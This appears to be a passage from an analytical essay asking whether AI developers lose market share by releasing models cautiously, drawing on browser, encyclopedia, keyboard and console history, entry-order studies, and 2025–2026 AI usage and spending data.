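Microsoft was late to build a browser because its senior managers hadn't thought one was worth having. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson describe a formal proposal in April 1994 to build one. The managers decided to add only basic internet connections to Windows, and put their hopes in an online service of their own. At the time Windows had around 100 million users, while only 4 to 6 million people were on any wide-area network.

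Market growth explains much of Netscape's decline. Its early users were a large share of a tiny market, and nearly everyone who would eventually use the web hadn't started yet. In the second half of 1997, Internet Explorer took 57% of new users and Navigator 39%. If a browser has 80% of users and wins 39% of newcomers while the number of users doubles, its share falls to about 60% even if no existing user leaves. Growth that fast helps latecomers whether they were late from caution or from bad judgement.

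Microsoft won over the newcomers mostly through distribution. The judge found that Internet Explorer began cutting deeply into Navigator's share when its third version came close to Navigator in quality, months before the fourth version won a significant number of reviews. Microsoft therefore had to catch up technically but didn't need a better browser. According to another part of the findings on the U.S. Department of Justice site, its executives had doubted that a free browser of equal quality would be enough, because Navigator had such a large installed base. They set out to restrict Netscape's access to computer makers and internet providers, the two channels through which most people got a browser.

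Bresnahan and Yin (2005), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices*, found from data on users that coming with a new computer affected which browser people used more than technical improvements did. Yin put the ratio at two to one in an interview that a blog reproduced as *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006). A later draft by Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, concludes that defaults were powerful mainly because many people didn't know a newer version existed and finding out took effort. The trouble of downloading an alternative was a minor reason. An AI assistant that comes with a phone or an office suite may well benefit in the same way if users don't know about newer alternatives.

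Losing users also made it harder for Netscape to compete later. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta's *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* points out that Netscape needed income from browsers to recover its development costs, while Microsoft was giving its own browser away. Microsoft could cover the expense with revenue from Windows. Netscape's loss of users did reduce its revenue and weaken its next product, but the loss was caused by a rival's monopoly, not a late launch.

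Internet Explorer took more than 90% of usage in the early 2000s, and Microsoft then waited five years between releasing its sixth and seventh versions. When Google launched Chrome in September 2008, Internet Explorer still had about two-thirds of usage. Chrome overtook it in 2012, and between July and September 2026 it accounted for 68.6% of human web traffic, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). Inertia protected Internet Explorer for a time, but Chrome improved much faster and eventually displaced it.

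People often credit Chrome's success to speed, but its faster release schedule also made it easier to hold back unfinished features. In Chromium Blog's *Release Early, Release Often* (2010), Google announced a new version roughly every six weeks, twice as often as before. Under the old schedule, a team with an unfinished feature had to rush it, delay everything else, or wait about three months for the next version. Under the new one, the feature could wait six weeks, so the team had less reason to ship it too early.

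Google shortened Chrome's release cycle to four weeks in 2021 and to two weeks in September 2026. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, give security as one reason. Bug reports from outsiders and automated AI tools now lead to more fixes, and an attacker can study a fix in Chrome's public code before users receive it, so a slower schedule leaves users exposed for longer. Google still practices staged release, sending each version to beta testers weeks before everyone else. Companies that need more time can stay on an eight-week schedule, though Google recommends the faster one as more secure.

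The heise online article *Google shortens Chrome browser release cycle from four to two weeks* attributes Chrome's dominance partly to the popularity of Google's search engine, YouTube and Gmail, so release speed was not the only cause. Distribution through existing products helped Google much as it had helped Microsoft.

### Nupedia and Wikipedia

Of the five contests, Nupedia's seems to fit the argument about careful release most closely. Jimmy Wales started the online encyclopedia in March 2000, with Larry Sanger as its paid editor-in-chief. Each article went through seven steps: assignment to an author, a search for a lead reviewer, that reviewer's assessment, an open review, copy-editing by appointed editors, open copy-editing, and final approval. Nupedia had finished about two dozen articles when it closed in 2003.

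Wikipedia opened in January 2001 as a place to draft articles that Nupedia's experts would then review. By the end of the year it had around 20,000 articles. Readers and writers were content with the unreviewed articles, and hardly anyone moved on to the reviewed ones. This is a discouraging precedent for a developer planning to use an open preview to feed a slower, more polished product.

Openness was part of the reason Wikipedia succeeded, but several open projects had already failed. Nieman Lab, reporting a talk by the researcher Benjamin Mako Hill, lists seven collaborative encyclopedias that came before Wikipedia, starting with Interpedia in 1993. Wikipedia differed partly because it felt familiar, since everyone knew what an encyclopedia article should look like. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's own newspaper, reports that scholars have also noticed that the early site benefited from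 having very few formal rules, because newcomers could simply start.

Wikipedia's lack of review eventually hurt someone outside the project. In May 2005 an anonymous user wrote that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The false claim stayed up for four months. That December the English Wikipedia stopped unregistered users from creating articles and introduced a way to block new and anonymous users from editing vulnerable pages. It adopted a stricter policy on biographies of living people in 2006, and volunteers wrote programs that undo vandalism automatically. In 2008 the German edition began holding back edits by new users until an established user had checked them.

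*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Aaron Halfaker and colleagues, argued that Wikipedia's quality-control tools turned away well-meaning newcomers and so helped cause a long decline in active editors, whose number had fallen by more than a third from its 2007 peak. Readers didn't leave, however, and no rival took Wikipedia's place. Sanger's Citizendium, started in 2006, asked contributors to use their real names and gave experts authority over content, and it never drew more than a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's writers.

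Wikipedia grew first and added care later, while the careful alternative failed both before Wikipedia existed and after it was established. Growing first worked because an encyclopedia can be corrected. Wikipedia removed the lie about Seigenthaler once somebody noticed it, and the harm was limited even though other sites had copied it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot correct or withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

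### The QWERTY dispute

In each of these contests the better product arguably won, at least by buyers' standards. The claim that caution cedes the market is more worrying if worse products can win and stay dominant. For decades the standard example of this was the typewriter keyboard.

The economist Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the QWERTY keyboard layout became fixed through a series of small historical accidents. Its makers arranged the keys partly to stop early type bars from jamming. Once schools taught touch-typing on it, typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists knew. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1936, but almost nobody switched, even though US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which David cited, suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.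 David blamed the need for machines and typists to match, the growing advantages of the common layout, and the cost of retraining.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard. They found the Navy study badly designed and noted that the Navy's own expert in the field was Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard. In a more careful test for the US government in 1956, ten experienced typists trained on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. A matching group that got extra practice on QWERTY improved more. Later ergonomic studies found an advantage for Dvorak of a few percent at most.

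If a typist spends 100 hours learning a new layout that saves 4% of typing time, it takes 2,500 hours of typing to recover those 100 hours, which for most people is many years of work. By this account, the market kept QWERTY because the alternative wasn't enough of an improvement to justify switching. Liebowitz and Margolis went on to argue that economists had no well-documented case of a market stuck with a clearly worse product when switching would have been worthwhile.

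Skeptics seem to be right that the QWERTY keyboard is poor evidence that markets reject much better products. It is decent evidence, though, that users can ignore slightly better ones for a century. A layout that was 4% better did not win users over because the gain wasn't worth the trouble of switching. Being late could hurt a careful developer in the same way if its model is only slightly better than its rival's.

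### How far the analogies reach

In all five contests, the earlier of the main rivals lost its lead. This pattern probably reflects which contests people remember, not a handicap from releasing first. People remember and write about reversals more than cases where the first company stayed ahead.

According to Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, IBM's usual thorough methods would have taken two or three years to design a personal computer, but the company gave its team less than a year. They argue that new standards can be set only in narrow windows of time, and IBM thought one was closing. The team used off-the-shelf parts, bought its operating system from a 32-person firm called Microsoft, and published the machine's technical details. The IBM PC became the standard, and other manufacturers then took advantage of this openness to sell copies of it. Someone could cite only the PC's early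 success as evidence that haste wins, or only the later copying as evidence that openness loses.

Which product counts as first also depends on which earlier attempts are included. Netscape was first only if one excludes Mosaic, the earlier browser from the University of Illinois. Atari followed Fairchild, and Nupedia followed at least five other projects. A historian will find a strong first-mover advantage when counting from the first successful product, but hardly any when counting from the first attempt.

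Each contest also happened only once, with many causes acting together, so claims about how it might otherwise have gone can't be tested. Most forecasters around 1980 expected sales of video recorders to level off when 15 to 30% of households had one. Sales didn't level off then, and Cusumano and colleagues think Sony might have recovered from its early mistakes if the market had grown as slowly as expected. Microsoft could also give away another copy of its browser for almost nothing, whereas every answer from a large AI model uses computing power that costs money, so a rival can't flood the market as cheaply.

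The main difficulty in applying these cases to AI is that "care" meant something different in them. Sony was protecting its brand, Nintendo its games and its margins, and Nupedia the accuracy of its articles. In nearly every case the restraint was meant to make the product better for its users, and when it worked, customers had a reason to pay for it. Many safeguards on AI models protect people who aren't customers. A filter that refuses to help break into a hospital's network protects the hospital but gives a worse product to the user it turns away, who may be a legitimate security tester. Nintendo's success as a gatekeeper is therefore weak evidence that a developer with strict filters will succeed.

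Few of these cases put third parties at risk, and their outcomes differ. Nintendo's restraint over *Mortal Kombat* lost it sales, although it was mostly protecting its own young players. Wikipedia's new rules after the Seigenthaler affair drove away editors but not readers, though by then it had no serious competitor.

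## Statistical studies of entry order, quality and openness

Marketing researchers have counted outcomes across dozens of product categories to estimate how often a company that goes first stays ahead, which famous contests can't show. Economists have estimated how much network effects mattered in a few markets with good sales records.

### How often pioneers keep their lead

Early studies found large advantages for pioneers. Many used PIMS, a database of companies' answers to questions about their own business units. In PIMS, pioneers held about 29% of their markets on average, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. A separate study of consumer brands estimated that the second brand to enter would get 71% as much market share as the first, and the third 58% as much. At those ratios, the pioneer would hold about 44% of a three-brand market.

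Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that these databases contained only survivors, because pioneers that had gone out of business couldn't fill in a questionnaire. Companies also decided for themselves whether they had been pioneers, and 52% of those in PIMS said they had.

Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written when each market was young. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books about 50 categories, and analysed 36 of those categories in detail, from chewing gum to personal computers. An earlier study had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, for example, but they found one that had gone on sale 14 years earlier. They then compared the pioneers with the "early leaders", the brands that led while each market was first growing quickly.

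| | Pioneers, all 36 categories | Pioneers, 16 postwar categories | Early leaders, all 36 categories | Early leaders, 16 postwar categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 44% | 8% | 6% |
| Average market share | 10% | 7% | 28% | 20% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 6% | 53% | 44% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and an average of five years after them in the postwar categories. Pioneers had an average market share of 10% when failures were counted and 19% when they were not, so leaving out failures explains about half of the gap between 10% and the roughly 30% in earlier research.

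The table's comparison is unfair to pioneers, so it doesn't show that waiting is better. Golder and Tellis identified the early leaders by their success, which partly explains the low failure rate, and the table leaves out the many other brands that entered late and had little success. A fairer comparison is with a typical brand. The study covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category, so a brand picked at random would lead about 10% of the time. Pioneers led 11% of the time. On this rough measure, pioneers were about as likely to lead as brands that entered at any other point.

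Golder and Tellis also measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer that eventually failed may have made good profits while it was alone in the market. The typical postwar pioneer led its market for five years.

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the reasons for first-mover advantage in 1988. According to Golder and Tellis, these included a lead in technology and the chance to secure scarce assets before rivals do. However, later entrants can copy the pioneer cheaply, technology and customers' needs can shift, and the pioneer may be slow to respond. A company doesn't have to sell first to have a technical lead or secure scarce assets. An AI developer that finishes a model but holds it back keeps its technical lead and can still sign contracts for chips. But it gives up the chance to sign customers who would then find it costly to leave.

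Entering first seems to be less of an advantage in markets like AI, where products improve quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which covers 36 product categories, reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared more about quality, and better where buyers cared more about variety.

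### The length of a head start

*Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage* argues that a pioneer's advantage depends on how long a brand has been on sale as well as on the order of entry. If only the order mattered, a careful developer beaten to launch by a day would lose as much as one beaten by a year.

*The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, a study of 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods, supports the second view. Pioneers with longer head starts had larger advantages, and second entrants needed more than two decades to catch up. That result covers only surviving brands, and people probably switch chatbots more readily than brands of soap, so two decades is probably far too long for AI.

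If the advantage grows with the head start, a few weeks should give a developer very little. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies measured a gap close to four weeks. The shortest average gap that Golder and Tellis found was five years, about 65 times as long as a four-week delay.

Most staged releases also involve a new version from a developer already in the market. OpenAI had been selling access to chatbots for years when it held back GPT-5.6. Research on entry order is more relevant to the first product of a new kind, such as the first AI agent that could do a company's bookkeeping unaided. For new versions of existing products, a more useful question is what happens when a smaller rival's product becomes better.

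### Better products against larger installed bases

Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win*, followed 19 markets for personal-computer software, hardware and online services through the 1980s and 1990s. They converted magazine reviews into quality scores from 2 to 10. They measured each brand's network by its market share over the previous three years, because customers replaced these products about every three years.

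Market leaders kept their position for only 3.8 years on average. Tellis and colleagues counted 34 cases in which a brand overtook a larger one in sales. In 30 of them, the smaller brand was already better or became better that year. Brands took the lead in sales an average of 2.2 years after taking the lead in quality. Microsoft's Excel was among the slower cases, passing Lotus 1-2-3 in reviews in 1989 and in market share in 1993. The change of leader also took four or five years in word processors and network operating systems, but two in personal finance software, which people seldom use to exchange files. Network effects seem to have delayed better products without preventing them from taking the lead.

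The estimates also give a rough idea of how long a loss lasts. A brand that scored one point higher in one year had about 1.4 percentage points more market share the next, and about three-quarters of any difference in share carried over each year. So a brand that trailed by one point for a single year and then caught up would be down 1.4 percentage points of share the next year, then 1.1, then 0.8. If the effect is proportional to time, a brand that trailed for three months would initially be down about a third of a percentage point.

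There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. Tellis and colleagues had people score the reviews using a guide that describes the top mark as "a market leader that offers exceptional performance", so popularity may have raised some quality scores. They checked for this and found that past quality helped predict market share, but past share didn't help predict quality. They also counted the change from DOS to Windows as a change of leader, although Microsoft sold both and Windows could run DOS programs.

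Their account of web browsers conflicts with the court evidence. In their data, Internet Explorer took the lead in sales a year after taking the lead in quality, which makes it a win for the better product. But according to the judge in the Microsoft case, Explorer's rise began months before its good reviews and owed much to distribution.

Tellis and colleagues accept that they didn't account for bundling, but reply that Quicken held off Microsoft Money even though Microsoft could install its own product on new computers. The court evidence is probably the better guide to browsers, because annual data can't show the order of two changes that happened months apart. But across all 19 markets, share followed quality too regularly for distribution to be the whole explanation.

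Other researchers have mostly accepted the result for software and qualified it elsewhere. Ratchford (2009) called the evidence for software compelling, despite titling the commentary *Quality May Not Win*. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the analysis for American video games from 1995 to 2007. They too found that quality and network size both mattered, but the strength of each varied over the life of a console generation. Clements and Ohashi (2004), in *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle*, found that between 1994 and 2002 a low introductory price worked well when a console was new, while a wider choice of games became more effective later.

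Zhu and Iansiti (2012), in *Entry into platform‐based markets*, modeled when a better new console can beat one with a larger installed base. The outcome depends on how much buyers gain from a wider choice of games and how much weight they give to games that don't exist yet. If both are large, people buy the console they expect to attract the most games, usually the established one, but if both are small enough, the better console can win.

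Zhu and Iansiti applied the model to Microsoft's Xbox, which reached American shops about a year after Sony's PlayStation 2. They estimated that the Xbox was slightly better and that network effects were too weak to protect Sony's lead, but the PlayStation 2 outsold the Xbox several times over worldwide. The model may have left out a factor such as the loyalty of Sony's customers from the first PlayStation, or Microsoft may not have had enough time to catch up before the next generation of consoles arrived. A late developer can therefore have a better product in a market open to newcomers and still finish far behind.

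### Network effects in the video recorder market

Video recorders provide the strongest statistical evidence that an installed base can decide a contest. *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies* (Park, 2004) modeled American buyers and manufacturers from 1981 to 1988 and found that VHS's network advantage explained at least 70.3% to 86.8% of the logarithm of its sales relative to Betamax.

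Because the measure is logarithmic, the network advantage multiplies sales. If VHS outsold Betamax by ten to one and the network advantage explained 70.3% of the logarithm of that ratio, VHS would have outsold Betamax by about two to one without the advantage. If it explained 86.8%, the ratio would have been about 1.4 to one.

Park's estimates begin in 1981, when VHS was already ahead, so they show how its lead grew but not how it began. They are consistent with the account of Cusumano and colleagues, who trace the early lead to JVC's manufacturing partners.

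Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, disagrees with the view that Beta would probably have lost anyway. Ohashi's estimates imply that Beta would likely have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively at the start. This simulation depends on assumptions about how JVC and its partners, which had plenty of factories, would have responded. But if Ohashi is right, the worry about caution has some basis, since a stronger push in the first few years could have won the market for good. However, Sony had gone on sale first, so its mistake in this account was selling too timidly after the launch.

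A later paper, *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment*, argues that both Park and Ohashi leave several problems unaddressed. Network effects are generally hard to estimate because, as a new technology spreads, prices fall and more people hear about it, so the installed base and new sales rise together even if neither causes the other. Park's and Ohashi's estimates may therefore be too high.

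A company can influence buyers before its product is ready by announcing it early. DIVX's backers announced their rival to the DVD before it was available. *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (Dranove and Gandal, 2003) found data generally consistent with the announcement temporarily slowing DVD sales. A limited preview of an AI model may slow adoption of competing models in the same way, though DIVX was off the market in about a year.

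### Giving access and giving up control

A platform's owner can let outsiders build on it while keeping control, or can also give up some control. Kevin Boudreau's *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010) compares these approaches across 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. When owners gave independent hardware makers more access, new devices appeared up to five times as fast. Giving up some control of the operating system as well increased the rate further, but the added effect was roughly ten times smaller.

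For AI, offering an API to any customer gives access, while publishing the weights gives up control. If Boudreau's result carries over, a careful developer gets most of the benefit of outside builders once its API is open to all customers, and a rival with open weights gains only a little more. The comparison is imperfect because open weights also let customers run a model on their own machines or choose the cheapest host. Boudreau also counted new devices, not sales.

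Some outsiders do want a say in how the platform is run. *From proprietary to collective governance* describes a platform where open access alone didn't attract contributors while it was unclear who was in charge. Contributions grew once participants could make decisions together through a structured process. These participants were helping to develop the platform itself, and companies that only sell products on top of it may care more about reliable access.

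Boudreau (2012), in *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom*, asked whether a platform can have too many builders. The study used data from Handango, an online shop that handled most sales of software for handheld computers, covering 28,960 titles by 5,973 producers on eight platforms from 1999 to 2004. Popular platforms attract more producers, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, so Boudreau used changes in the American job market, since programmers moved into handheld software when there was less work elsewhere.

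Each additional producer added about one and a half product lines, however many producers the platform already had. This is partly because Boudreau counted two producers of similar games as two lines. Existing producers took longer to update their software when more rivals entered their genre. Producers in other genres slightly sped up updates, probably by attracting more users, but the overall effect was slower updates. Later arrivals also sold less. On the three largest platforms, none of the late entrants produced a top-100 title.

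These results suggest that a developer doesn't need every builder at once. In *Too Many Complementors* (2007), an earlier draft, Boudreau found that new software development slowed once a platform had more than several hundred software firms, and argued that careful control of entry would have produced more software. A preview for several hundred well-chosen companies might therefore give a developer much of the benefit of general availability. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 had only around 20 partners.

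But the strongest builders in Boudreau's data also came early, and fewer than 1% of producers sold software for more than one platform. A developer that opened late in such a market could find the best builders already committed elsewhere. This risk is smaller in AI if builders can switch models easily.

### From years to weeks

Nearly all the lags in these studies lasted years, but customers in those markets bought much less often than AI customers do. In the 19 markets that Tellis and colleagues followed, a better product took 2.2 years to lead in sales, or about three-quarters of the three years between purchases. If the same ratio held for AI, a better model would take the lead in about three weeks among customers who pay monthly and in about nine months among those on one-year contracts.

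During a two-month delay, monthly customers would have time to leave, but they could return just as quickly once the careful developer released its model. If annual contracts come up for renewal evenly through the year, only one in six would come up during the delay, but a customer who left would probably be gone for a year. So a developer that sells mainly to consumers should expect a larger but shorter loss than one that sells mainly to businesses.

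Even monthly customers probably take longer than three weeks to switch. Browser users in the 1990s could change products whenever they liked, yet Internet Explorer took about a year to lead the market after it passed Netscape in the reviews. Habit and lack of information slow switching, as contracts do. This helps a careful developer keep its customers during a delay, but makes it harder to win back those who leave.

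A developer that is late with every release loses more market share than one that is late once. In the estimates from Tellis and colleagues, a brand that always trails by one point ends up with a market share about 5.8 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have. A developer that releases every model two months late in a four-month cycle, and trails by one point until each release, is behind half the time. Its share would eventually be about 2.9 percentage points lower, and would stay there for as long as the delays continued.

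## Usage and spending data from the AI market

In the software markets of the 1980s and 1990s, a better product took about two years to overtake an established one. Researchers can track shifts in the AI market much more quickly, because the routing service OpenRouter publishes daily token counts for each model.

### How customers react to a new model

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected usage data for 249 models from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three releases: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each time, use of the new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks.

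Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while usage of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. No competing model visibly lost users to either Gemini model, which Fradkin interprets as new demand. If Anthropic had held Claude 3.7 back for two months, its customers would probably have kept using Claude 3.5. If Google had held back Gemini 2.0 Flash, it would have missed this new demand, some of which might have gone to whoever released a cheap, fast model next.

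This evidence is weaker than it appears. Traffic on OpenRouter grew about fivefold in those three months, so a rival whose use stayed flat was losing share quickly. The method also works only if nothing else important happened around each release. Gemini 2.5 Pro was free at first, with usage limits.

Fradkin also looked at four popular apps, two for programming and two for chatting with invented characters, and found a mix of models in all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both programming apps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. The mix shows that the companies building these apps hadn't tied themselves to one developer. It doesn't prove that each person uses several models, since the totals would look the same if different users each stuck to a different model.

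Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and a version of it scored lower on a well-known coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that Claude had qualities the benchmarks missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. Customers will evidently stay with a model that costs more and scores lower, which protects a careful developer during a delay but also makes it harder for that developer to win competitors' customers afterwards.

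### Token share and money

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to closed models from the American developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models of the four | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
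| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

In the first of those weeks, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. A year later, the American share had hardly changed. It then fell by almost two-thirds in six months, even though the four companies' volume nearly tripled, because other models accounted for 83% of the growth in total volume.

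Most of the gain went to Chinese models. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, puts them at about 2% of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025 and more than half by the summer of 2026. By the week ending 1 November, they had processed more tokens than American models for 27 weeks in a row, according to the Chinese business reporter 吕 (2026) in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*. Their lead therefore began in late April, so the US order that took Fable 5 off the market in June can't have started it.

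Price is the obvious explanation for Chinese models' large share on OpenRouter. Open models cost American businesses an average of about $0.13 per million tokens in 2026, against $0.70 for closed ones, according to survey figures reported by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The figures come from *2026* (2026), the annual report of Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. In a year, open models rose from 11% to 19% of the tokens that businesses used but fell from 6% to 4% of what they spent on models. Chinese models took 89% of the open-model spending, so they account for less than 4% of American companies' model spending, although they have most of the market on OpenRouter.

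The shift may be speeding up. According to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026), Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, found that open-weight models' share of its customers' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Ramp, which handles business payments, saw a smaller increase. In July, 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for services that host open models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). Surveys on this subject deserve some suspicion, because 27% of the companies that answered the question in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) couldn't confidently say which of their models were open-weight.

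OpenRouter is a small and unrepresentative part of the market. Asplund estimates that in July 2026 it was earning $140 million a year from a fee of about 5%, which implies about $2.8 billion of annual spending. That is under 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo Ventures estimates businesses spend on using AI. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, and companies that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider. Programming and role-playing apps are heavily overrepresented. A company that wants to switch between cheap models also has more use for a router than one that has settled on Claude, so the data probably overstate both the Chinese share and how easily customers switch.

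Tokens are also a poor measure of work. On one standard set of tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 generated about 130 million output tokens, while the median model generated 63 million, so a wordy model can double its token share without doing any more for its users. Software agents add to the problem because they call models repeatedly. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links them to the rapid growth in OpenRouter's volume. By autumn 2026, agents accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. A few companies moving their agents to a cheaper model could shift the rankings without many people changing their habits.

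### What investors made of two Chinese releases

Taboga compared the stock market's reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. American technology shares fell by about 3% both times, but different companies had the largest falls.

The chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025, when investors took R1 to mean that developers could train good models on far fewer chips. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models but wasn't cheap. Running a full set of benchmarks on it cost 57% less than on Claude Fable 5, the most expensive of the leading models, but more than three times as much as on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Nvidia fell 4.6% after K3's release. Two other Chinese developers fell most, Zhipu by 35% and MiniMax by 17%. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet publicly traded, fell 1.8% and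 5.0%.

Taboga concludes that open weights mostly hurt companies that sell a similar model and little else. Customers of the American developers also buy coding tools, reliable servers and contracts, which don't come with downloaded weights. Moonshot's experience supports this, because within days of the launch it had to stop taking new subscribers for lack of computing power. The market evidence is weaker because both episodes fell during earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a general fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of either release.

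### Which developers businesses pay

Menlo Ventures' successive surveys are the longest record of which companies sell models to businesses. The measure differs slightly between surveys, since the latest figures are for API spending and the earlier ones are for market share, more loosely defined.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
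| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | not given | not given | 20% | 21% | 9% |

The 2023 and 2024 figures appear in Willison (2024), a programmer's blog, and those for mid-2025 in BigDATAwire.

OpenAI was first to market by a wide margin and lost half its share in less than two years. This shouldn't have happened if an AI developer's lead were self-reinforcing, as in Arthur's model. Google's fall from 21% to 9% in a single year suggests that shares move a lot, though Anthropic's climb could be the early stage of a self-reinforcing lead.

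OpenAI lost few customers as its market share fell. In mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had done neither. Total spending had grown from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. If the shares in the table apply to spending, OpenAI's sales rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion as its share fell by nine points. As with Netscape, new customers decided the outcome. When a careful developer delays a release in such a market, it loses more from new customers who start elsewhere than from existing customers who leave, and it can compete for later customers once its model is out.

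Other surveys differ on the size of Anthropic's lead, and on whether it has one. The investment firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at 100 very large companies and found that OpenAI received 56% of their model spending, which EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* attributes partly to first-mover advantage. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 27% at about the same time. The a16z survey left out AI coding startups, which are among the heaviest users of Claude, and this probably explains part of the gap. Both surveys found OpenAI's share shrinking and Anthropic's growing.

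Payment records are stronger evidence than surveys, though they cover only one company's clients. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those buying AI. Some of these companies may have one team on Claude and another on ChatGPT, but they would still have an account with either developer if they wanted to return to it. Newcomers can also gain customers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went from 4.1% of Ramp's customers to 6.3% in a month.

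These figures all leave out consumers. OpenAI has the largest base of consumer subscribers, according to Taboga, and the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that most people who use AI every day pay nothing. A consumer who gets used to ChatGPT may never compare it with Gemini or Claude, much as browser users in the 1990s often didn't know a newer version existed. So OpenAI's early start may help it more with consumers than it has with businesses.

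### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion, as Mills (2026) reported that month in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI had given investors a $70 billion figure to make the comparison fairer, which reduces Anthropic's lead from about $31 billion to about $11 billion.

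Even the adjusted comparison is rough. According to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, which relays a Bloomberg report, investors who tried to convert one company's figure into the other's decided they lacked the information. A fast-growing company's run rate also exceeds its actual revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate had passed $9 billion by the end of 2025, but its actual revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion.

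Still, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI from far behind. Its run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025, while OpenAI's was $13 billion that August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Coding seems to be the main reason for the change. Claude was already the most popular model in programming apps in Fradkin's data from early 2025. Menlo estimates that sales of the big AI developers' coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Among Ramp's customers, engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that can be assigned to a department.

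Anthropic's focus on businesses helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of coding, which businesses most wanted to buy. The focus also made the company dependent on few customers. Kharazian found that 1% of the businesses on Ramp generate 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and that many of these businesses are technology companies backed by venture capital. Such companies can afford to test each new model and may quickly switch to another provider.

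Computing power looks more like a requirement for Anthropic's growth than its cause. The company has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity, but Mills reports that it signed many of these deals after the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue already exceeded OpenAI's. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion, so both companies had ambitious plans.

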